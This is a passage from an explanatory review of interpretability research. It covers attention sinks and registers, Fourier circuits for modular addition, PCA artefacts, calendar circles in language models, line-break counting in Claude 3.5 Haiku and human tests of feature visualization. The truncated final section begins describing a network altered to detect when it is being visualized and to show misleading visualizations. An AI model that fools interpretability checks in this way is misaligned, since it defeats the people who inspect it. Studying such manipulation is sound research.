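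Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes show that the tokens contain this information, but not that the network retrieves it.

### Spare tokens

If the network is reusing background patches because it needs somewhere to work, it should stop when it has a better place. Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens to the input, which they called registers after the small memory slots in a computer's processor. Registers start with the same learned values for every image, and the network's final output ignores them. The team trained three kinds of network with and without four registers:

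| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Objects found by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The high-norm patches disappeared from all three models, and the attention maps became smooth. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots. The changes in the first two columns are small enough that they could be variation between training runs, but the improvement in object discovery for DINOv2 and DeiT-III is too large for that. OpenCLIP didn't improve because LOST used its value vectors, which hardly reflected the high norms even without registers.

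The remedy's success is good evidence for part of the diagnosis. The high norms moved to the registers, which should not have happened if blank backgrounds simply triggered a numerical fault, because the backgrounds were still there. The information about the image moved too. In a test on aircraft, a probe on the high-norm patches of a network without registers scored 73.3 percent, and a probe on the register of a network with one scored 71.1 percent, while ordinary patches hardly changed.

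However, the remedy doesn't show what the network was doing in those patches. The network would use the registers whether it had been storing information about the image in the patches or only directing its attention somewhere harmless. Darcet and colleagues also couldn't determine which aspects of training cause the high-norm tokens.

### The first token in language models

Visualizations had revealed a similar pattern in language models years earlier. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) introduced a tool that displays every head's attention pattern as a thumbnail. In GPT-2, many heads directed nearly all their attention to the first token. Vig guessed that this happens when the text doesn't contain the feature a head responds to, and suggested giving the model a dedicated "null position". Two months later, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention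 in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) reported that the first token received 57 percent of attention on average, and excluded it from the analysis as uninformative.

An engineering failure drew more attention to this pattern. To save memory during long conversations, engineers tried keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models failed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. They measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

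Xiao and colleagues then plotted attention in a smaller Llama-2 model and saw that heads beyond the first two layers attended heavily to the first token. To test whether the opening words or their position mattered, the team replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity rose only to 5.60, so position mattered far more. They called these initial tokens attention sinks. A head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere, as induction heads do with the start marker, and every later token can attend to the first one.

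*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected sinks to a few enormous numbers in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 10,000 times the typical size. Three-dimensional plots show them as isolated spikes, but the paper doesn't say whether a plot led to their discovery, and engineers already knew that very large activations made models hard to compress. Setting four of these numbers to zero cut average accuracy on a set of tests from 69 to 37 percent, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the spikes, but they don't have to carry information about the text.

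### Registers without information

Sun and colleagues applied the same reasoning to vision transformers. In DINOv2 models with registers, they replaced each register's vector after every layer with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could hold no information about the current image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes.

They proposed that registers provide a constant. If S is the set of tokens that attract most of the attention, a head's output at one position is

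Σ aᵢvᵢ (over i in S) + Σ aᵢvᵢ (over all other i)

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is its value vector. If the value vectors in S are the same for every image, the first sum acts much like a fixed bias. This is a serious problem for the idea that the network retrieves what it stores there, at least for classification. The network may contain the information that the probes found without using it. Sun and colleagues didn't test segmentation or object discovery this way, though.

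### Ten neurons that place the bright patches

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, looked for the components that create high-norm tokens. In a version of OpenCLIP, the norms jumped after the neurons of layer 6, and the class token's attention to those patches rose right afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active on the patch with the highest norm. Heatmaps of three of these neurons matched the map of high norms almost exactly.

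The team intervened to test whether the neurons cause the high norms, which a matching heatmap can't show. They ranked neurons in the earlier layers by their average activation on high-norm patches and selected the top ten as "register neurons". For each one, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to that patch, and the team could arrange several bright patches in the shape of a heart. The same edit had little effect with randomly chosen neurons, even when the team gave them the register neurons' high activations. The intervention provides evidence of the fourth grade, and the comparison with random neurons is a good control.

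The team could then add a register to a trained network by appending a blank token and moving the activations to it. With DINOv2, this raised LOST's score on one dataset from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. They also moved the high norms onto misleading text in photographs shown to CLIP. The text then fooled the model 7.5 percent of the time, down from 50.5 percent and about as rarely as when they painted over it. This confirms that a patch loses its content when it becomes a high-norm token.

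Another experiment supports the idea of a constant. Switching off the register neurons in OpenCLIP reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent when the team gave each head one extra key and value, fixed at their averages over 1,000 images. The network evidently needs something to attend to, but for this task that something can be the same for every image.

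Register neurons would be easy to misread from the dataset images that activate them most. Those images would probably show plain backgrounds, and a viewer might call one of the neurons a sky detector. Jiang and colleagues argue that the neurons' role doesn't depend on the image's content, so comparing their activations with image features can't reveal it. The study doesn't explain why the neurons activate on particular patches, or rule out that attention heads also contribute to the high norms.

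### Two uses for the same bright patch

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that two different mechanisms look the same in an attention map, so the map can't show which one a head is using. The head may attend to a sink to do nothing, or it may copy the same vector from the sink to every position.

The value vectors distinguish the two. Suppose a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ. The length of the sink's value vector v must then satisfy

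‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.11. A head can therefore do nothing by attending to a sink only if the sink's value vector is very short. In the largest DINOv2 model, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers often had value vectors of normal length, and the heads attending to them added nearly the same vector at every position.

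Setting the value vectors to zero had little effect for the first group but substantially changed the network's output for the second. Even in the second group, Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a sink's value vector with one from a different image made much less difference than replacing it with an ordinary patch's vector. The deeper heads therefore copy something, but most of it is the same for every image. This makes it unlikely that sinks serve as a memory for the current image, as originally proposed, at least in the heads tested.

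They also trained a network whose heads could reduce their own output directly. The do-nothing sinks disappeared, as one would expect if heads had used them to reduce their output. But the other kind increased from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so removing one reason for bright patches doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) propose instead that high-norm patches carry texture and background while registers carry meaning. They used sparse autoencoders on the small version of DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues had found no separate group of high-norm tokens. They selected the 2.37 percent of patches with the largest norms, which may have been ordinary patches with slightly longer vectors. Removing the five most active features from the registers also did about as much damage as removing the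 five least active, so the damage is weak evidence about what those features mean.

Researchers have not settled on an account for language models either. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes a proposal that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens, which might otherwise become too alike. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that sinks and massive activations have different roles and occur together largely because of where the standard design normalizes its vectors. Changing that part of the design separated the two. They concluded that massive activations act like extra fixed parameters, while sinks push individual heads towards reading from nearby tokens.

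## Circles and helices in plots of activations

Circles, waves and helices are easy to recognize in plots of activations, and researchers have found them both in tiny networks that do arithmetic and in commercial language models. It is much harder to find out whether a network uses the shape to compute. Two different algorithms can produce the same circle, just as two mechanisms can produce the same bright patch in an attention map. The usual way of drawing these plots can also make very ordinary data look like a circle.

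### Waves in a network that adds

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where four hours after ten is two. a + b modulo P is the remainder when a + b is divided by P. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition with P = 113. Given the tokens for a, b and an equals sign, it had to predict the answer c. The tokens were only labels, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

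The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized them but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 more passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

The paper credits Tom Lieberum with discovering that the network's internal values are periodic, but doesn't specify which plot he was looking at. The periodicity is obvious in the paper's heatmaps, which have a on one axis and b on the other, with colour showing either one neuron's activation or the attention one head gives to a. The same pattern repeats at regular intervals across each grid. Nanda's clue in Othello-GPT was a similar regularity, the alternation of moves.

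A Fourier transform, the standard tool for periodic data, rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Nanda and his co-authors applied it to the embedding matrix, which holds the vector for each input number. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number goes from 0 to 112, and there are 56 distinct frequencies. Only six were strong in the embedding, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

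The heatmaps suggested waves, and the transform identified them. Neither explains how waves help with addition, which Nanda worked out from the weights. For each frequency, let w = 2πk/P. The network represents a as the angle wa, in the form of two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The attention heads and neurons then combine the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

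sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

From these, the output weights compute a score for every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c))

If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of P, the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Suppose P is 7, a is 3 and b is 6. The sum is 9, so the answer is 2. The table shows the scores from two frequencies:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
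|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to identify the correct answer, but the margin over the closest wrong answer is only 0.38. Adding a second frequency widens the margin to 1.60, because different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. With P = 113, any single frequency gives a margin of only about 0.0015, which would explain why the network uses several.

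The weights fit this account closely. The matrix that maps the neurons to the outputs can be approximated with an error below 0.55 percent using only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were well described by a simple formula in the waves of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent.

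In the ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the components that belong to the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. The loss was already tiny, so this made no practical difference, but it shows that the removed components were noise for this task. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

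The team also used the explanation to study training. They measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage, and found that the addition circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came while the network was losing its memorized answers. Nanda told AXRP that he had tried to understand the finished network and that what happened during training "just fell out". This comes close to the fifth grade of evidence, because an explanation of the finished network led to a discovery about its training.

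### Two algorithms on the same circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer, and the other was identical except that its attention weights were the same for every input. PCA plots of either network's embeddings usually showed the numbers on a circle. Only the ordinary transformer added angles, though anyone who knew the earlier result would have concluded from the plots that both did.

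Zhong et al. call the method of adding angles the Clock. It requires the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies value vectors by weights that depend on the input. The network with constant attention can't multiply this way, and it learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza begins by averaging the two vectors. If E(a) is the point on the circle for a, then

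(E(a) + E(b)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The direction of the average depends on the sum of the two numbers, and its length depends on their difference. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The average for 1 and 3 lies at 60 degrees, 0.87 of the way to the rim. The average for 0 and 4, which have the same sum, lies in the same direction but only halfway out. The numbers 7 and 9 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, but their average lies at 240 degrees, directly opposite the other two. All pairs with the same answer therefore fall on one line through the centre. The network has to identify that line and treat both ends alike, as if each answer were two opposite slices of a pizza. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and neurons can compute absolute values easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

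The method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The average of 1 and 7 is at the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. This shows up in the formulas for the score of an answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Pizza algorithm, the correct answer's score shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues checked this by drawing a heatmap of this score with a − b along one axis. The network with constant attention produced clear bands, and the ordinary one didn't. Both algorithms start from the same circle, so a plot of the embeddings couldn't have distinguished them. The heatmap did because the score depends on a − b differently in each algorithm.

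The team also measured the difference in two ways. On a scale where 0 means that a − b fully determines the correct answer's score and 1 means that it has no effect, the network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The second test compared the effects of small changes to the two input vectors. The Pizza uses only their average, so changing the vector for a should affect the output exactly as the same change to the vector for b would. The two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

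Each network had several circles at different frequencies. When the researchers kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75 percent could have seemed like decent support for the Clock formula.

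That network's embedding also contained circles it barely used. Three main circles were enough for 99.7 percent accuracy, but three others, just as visible in the plots, gave only 16.7 percent. The team suspects that the second three had compensated for the Pizza's weakness earlier in training and then lost their importance.

The original explanation of modular addition still stands, since it rested on weights and ablations, but these findings show that similar plots alone don't justify applying it to another network. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks used neither and arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. Related waves also appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*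 (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers represented by pictures also encodes the numbers as waves and combines them with the trigonometric formulas.

### How a projection makes a circle

PCA positions points according to how similar they are to one another. Suppose a network has a vector for each season, with a similarity of 1 between a season and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones:

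| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coordinates in a PCA plot come from the eigenvectors of this table of similarities between the four seasons. One eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which PCA discards when it subtracts the average. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Plotting one against the other puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle in the right order. We assumed only that neighbouring seasons are more alike than opposite ones. With more items in the ring, the eigenvectors become sine and cosine waves. If the items form a line with two ends, plotting the first two components gives an arc.

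Neuroscientists have met this problem often. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Maxwell Shinn on what he calls phantom oscillations. Shinn showed that PCA produces waves from signals that merely change smoothly, or that have the same form but are shifted in time. The appendix of *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains why shifts have this effect. Suppose every brain cell's activity follows the same bump z(t), but each cell i is early by a slightly different time τᵢ. Then

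z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ · z′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the bump. PCA reports the bump and its slope as two components, although there was only one signal. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulates cells of this kind, and the plot of the first two components is a horseshoe.

One way to exclude such artefacts is to shuffle the data and see whether the shape remains. The shuffle has to preserve whatever might produce the shape by itself, or the shape may disappear even when it is an artefact. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes how the first shuffles used on recordings of brain activity couldn't distinguish meaningful rotations from trivial ones, and how a later version kept the correlations between cells while rearranging the rest.

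Phantom oscillations can also be recognized by their frequencies, because according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), each component has its own frequency and the lowest frequencies explain the most variation. The waves in Nanda's network don't fit this pattern. Smoothness would have favoured frequencies 1, 2 and 3, but the network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, and at 52 they are nearly on opposite sides of the circle. Nanda and colleagues also found these waves with a Fourier transform and removed them from the network, so their evidence doesn't depend on PCA.

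### The days of the week

Circles in language models are harder to defend this way, because their points tend to fall in calendar order, as they would in the artefact. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity, reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time, and looked at PCA plots of the results. The published plots show the components that made the circle clearest, usually the second and third, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the group was active.

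Chance is unlikely to explain the circle of months, even though choosing the best view from many plots can make chance patterns look impressive. There are about 20 million ways to arrange twelve months around a circle, not counting rotations and reflections, and only one matches the calendar. A more plausible concern is that neighbouring months get similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. The circle would then be real but might have no role in any computation.

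The team developed two statistical tests for whether a flat pattern is really two-dimensional or could be split into simpler features. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three they had picked by eye ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. This supports their choice, though a circle that reflects only similar sentences could also pass the tests.

The interventions are better evidence. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a circle to the activations at the word "Monday", moved the activation to another day's position on that circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. The circle's plane therefore contains nearly everything these models use to identify the day in the prompt.

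That does not show that the models add by moving around the circle. GPT-2 has the circles too, yet it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as which month comes six months after August. If the model rotates around the circle of months, it should go straight to February, but if it treats August as 8, it should first compute 14 and then convert that to February.

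They located the part of the activations that holds the result and copied that part from month questions into ordinary sums such as "a + b =". The model then answered with numbers like 14, and sometimes 114. Counting either form as correct, it gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copied results of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve. The circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, but the model had already combined the two inputs in layer 18.

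Llama does use circles for the sum, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periodic features on ordinary addition, then used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to steer at ten times the features' natural size, so they suspect that these features alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, each contributing mainly to one period. The results are compatible with the earlier interventions, because moving "August" to another place on the circle of months would change which number the model adds.

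Another claim about the weekday circle, that it represents time continuously, has held up less well. Engels and colleagues based it on plots of Mistral's activations for phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", which were shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, saw similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far. Clock times shifted them by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

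They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway to that of the neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside that plane.

The space between the days doesn't seem to represent uncertainty either. When a sentence said that a flight left sometimes on one day and sometimes on another, activations moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the two days. In 32,799 excerpts from the web, the activations formed seven separate clusters after the team subtracted the effect of the preceding text. The ring in the plots is a smooth curve that researchers drew through seven averages, and Gupta and colleagues found nothing that fills the gaps. Days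 are discrete, though, so a circle for something continuous, such as colour, might behave differently.

### Counting characters

The number of characters in a line is close to continuous, and tracking it helps a language model predict line breaks. Emails, source code and scanned books often break lines at a fixed width, so the model has to detect when the next word won't fit. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei described a single cell in an older kind of language model that tracked the position in a line. Their model read one character at a time, whereas current models read tokens of varying length and have to compute how many characters each contains.

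Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

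Before they saw any striking shape, the researchers tried probes and patching. They made little progress, in hindsight because they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features excite or inhibit one another on a particular prompt. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. One was active when the previous line had been 40 to 60 characters long, and another when the current line had reached 35 to 50 characters. Several counting features were often active together at different strengths, which suggested to the team that they were samples from a continuous curve.

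The team averaged every feature's activation at each character count and found ten with smooth, overlapping humps, much like the tuning curves of the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The humps get wider as the count rises. They then averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components captured 95 percent of the variation. In the first three, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix.

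A linear probe would not have revealed that the character count lies on a helix, because it can predict the count from a point's height on the helix without detecting the twist. The probe's R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, could easily have led someone to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line.

PCA would draw a twisting curve from any 150 vectors that change gradually, so the helix in the plot proves little by itself. To illustrate a closely related effect, Gurnee and colleagues imagined 150 points around a ring, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressed them into five dimensions. As points got further apart, their similarity then fell below zero and rose above it again, a pattern they call ringing, and the curve developed ripples. They found the same ringing among the vectors for the counts, the features and the probe weights, so the model seems to do some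 of this compression itself.

A curve that winds through six dimensions lets the model keep neighbouring counts apart with activations of moderate size. With 150 perpendicular directions, the model could separate the counts perfectly, but they would take up many more dimensions. On a single line, it would have to crowd the counts together or use enormous values. Almost any efficient way of packing the counts would look like a helix, so the shape is weak evidence of what the model does with them, and the weights of certain attention heads are better evidence.

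### From a count to a line break

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count i with the line width k, which it represents on a second curve. Heads that the team calls boundary heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. In a simplified version with plain circles, each character is 2 degrees and the head rotates the count by 10 characters. The score between the current token and the previous line break is then

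cos(2° × (i + 10 − k))

If the line width is 50, the score is 0.5 at a count of 10, 0.94 at a count of 30 and 1 at a count of 40. The head therefore attends most to the line break when ten characters remain, and the same rotation works for any line width. If the model stored i and k as single numbers and multiplied them, the score would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the boundary.

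One head can't measure the distance precisely, because its response rises and falls. The first boundary head, for example, would give similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses several heads with different rotations, and their combined output separates all the distances in the relevant range.

In the late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The team built such a boundary from averages and tested it on real text. Given one position where a new line should start and one where it shouldn't, it ranked them correctly 91 percent of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model predicts the next word incorrectly.

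Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the role of the count with two interventions. When they removed the components that hold the character count from an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random dimensions. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If μ(i) is the average activation at count i, they replaced the activation x with

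x − μ(42) + μ(c)

for various values of c. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they edited only the six dimensions from the PCA plot. The same kind of edit worked on the representation of the characters remaining. The team also reports "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's count by interfering with particular attention heads.

These experiments show that the model uses the information in those six dimensions, but not that the curve's shape matters. The replacement would also have worked if the 150 averages had been scattered at random and later layers had learned each one separately. The evidence that the model uses the shape comes from the boundary heads, because a single rotation can line up all the counts with all the widths only if both sets lie on matching curves.

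The paper also explains how the model computes the count. Five heads in the first layer estimate it fairly well, and eleven heads in the first two layers do better. Each counting head uses the previous line break as an attention sink for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The amount of attention still on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head multiplies this number by about four characters per token and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of each first-layer head lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together, so plotting these heads one at a time would not have revealed it.

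*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looks for the same structure in public models and finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. The paper's sparse autoencoders contain position features with similar humps, but automatically generated descriptions of those features often don't mention counting.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether a neater helix makes a model better at line breaking. One version of a model received extra training on line breaking, and another received training that pushed its representation of character counts towards an ideal helix. The first missed the correct position by an average of 4.6 characters and the second by 7.3, although the second model's curve was more helical over the full range of counts (R² of 0.34 against 0.19).

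## Experiments on how well people read pictures of network internals

The discoveries described so far all succeeded. A researcher who misreads a plot and drops the idea usually has nothing to publish, so we can't estimate from these cases how often visual inspection succeeds. To measure that, researchers have to pick neurons without regard to how clear they look, show pictures of them to people who don't know the answer, and count the mistakes. A research group in Tübingen has done this three times with image networks.

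### Guessing which photograph excites a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict which images activate neurons in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. The 18 reference images were either feature visualizations or photographs from ImageNet.

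The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualizations and 92 percent with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The team had included the photographs as a simple baseline and didn't expect them to work better than the feature visualizations.

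If participants either know the answer or guess, the share of trials in which they knew it is 2a − 1, where a is their accuracy. By this rough measure, they knew the answer in 64 percent of trials with feature visualizations and 84 percent with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people, found a wider gap, with accuracy of 72 percent for visualizations and 91 percent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65 percent for visualizations and 73 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than people who knew nothing about neural networks. Neurons that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference wasn't significant. This makes it less likely that published visualizations look clear only because someone chose the best ones, although a study with ten participants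 could easily miss a modest effect.

The photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles real images, which seems right. Another weakness of the task is that participants could do well by matching the general look of the images. Someone who thinks a neuron detects dogs' heads when it detects fur will still choose the photograph of the dog. Four participants said that their first gut feeling was the more reliable guide, and the researchers were often surprised that people had chosen correctly.

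### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization say that it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more. For example, someone who knows that a neuron responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

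Each of five groups had 50 online participants. The group without reference images was right 60 percent of the time, and the group with feature visualizations about 68 percent. The groups that saw photographs, or a mixture of photographs and visualizations, were right 66 to 67 percent of the time. The fifth group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. These images nearly reveal the answer, but they didn't help more than the other reference images.

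Two simple rules did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63 percent, and so did always choosing the one whose square covered the plainer region. Carelessness doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

The square had a fixed size, so it was often larger or smaller than the part of the image that mattered. Accuracy also varied a lot between neurons. It was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance or just above it for most. The study therefore doesn't rule out that people can sometimes see what causes a response, but it is evidence against the claim that feature visualizations reveal causes better than photographs do, because the task was well suited to showing such an advantage.

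### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Researchers had reasons to hope that networks larger than InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, would be easier to read. A network with more neurons has less need to represent several features in each one, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 neurons from nine networks. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

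With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, though they did slightly worse on the most modern designs than on InceptionV1. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where the team tested them, and they tended to help least in the most accurate networks. Training a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input made its visualizations more useful, but photographs were still much better. Later layers were clearly easier to read in the two CLIP models, while depth made no clear difference in most of the others. The CLIP result is consistent with Goh's team finding many recognizable subjects near the end of CLIP.

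The team then made the task harder for two of the networks. The earlier test photographs had come from the extreme ends of each neuron's range, so the researchers now chose slightly less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it fell almost to chance. It dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

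The harder task could have been unfair if each neuron had a separate cluster of very strong responses with a different cause. The team checked and found that activations tapered off smoothly instead. Neurons that were easy in the original task weren't reliably easy in the harder one. People had apparently learned what a neuron's most extreme images look like, but this told them little about how it responds to other images.

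These experiments give a reasonable estimate of what someone learns at first from the standard display of the images that most activate a neuron. Unlike the researchers who studied curve neurons, participants couldn't draw their own stimuli, inspect the weights or look at images that activated the neuron moderately. The experiments also tested single neurons, so they don't measure how well people would read directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

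### Networks built to mislead

The altered version of InceptionV1 in which output neurons display one another's visualizations depends on a small circuit that Geirhos and colleagues added to it. Suppose neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. The team trained a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualization. They then added three neurons:

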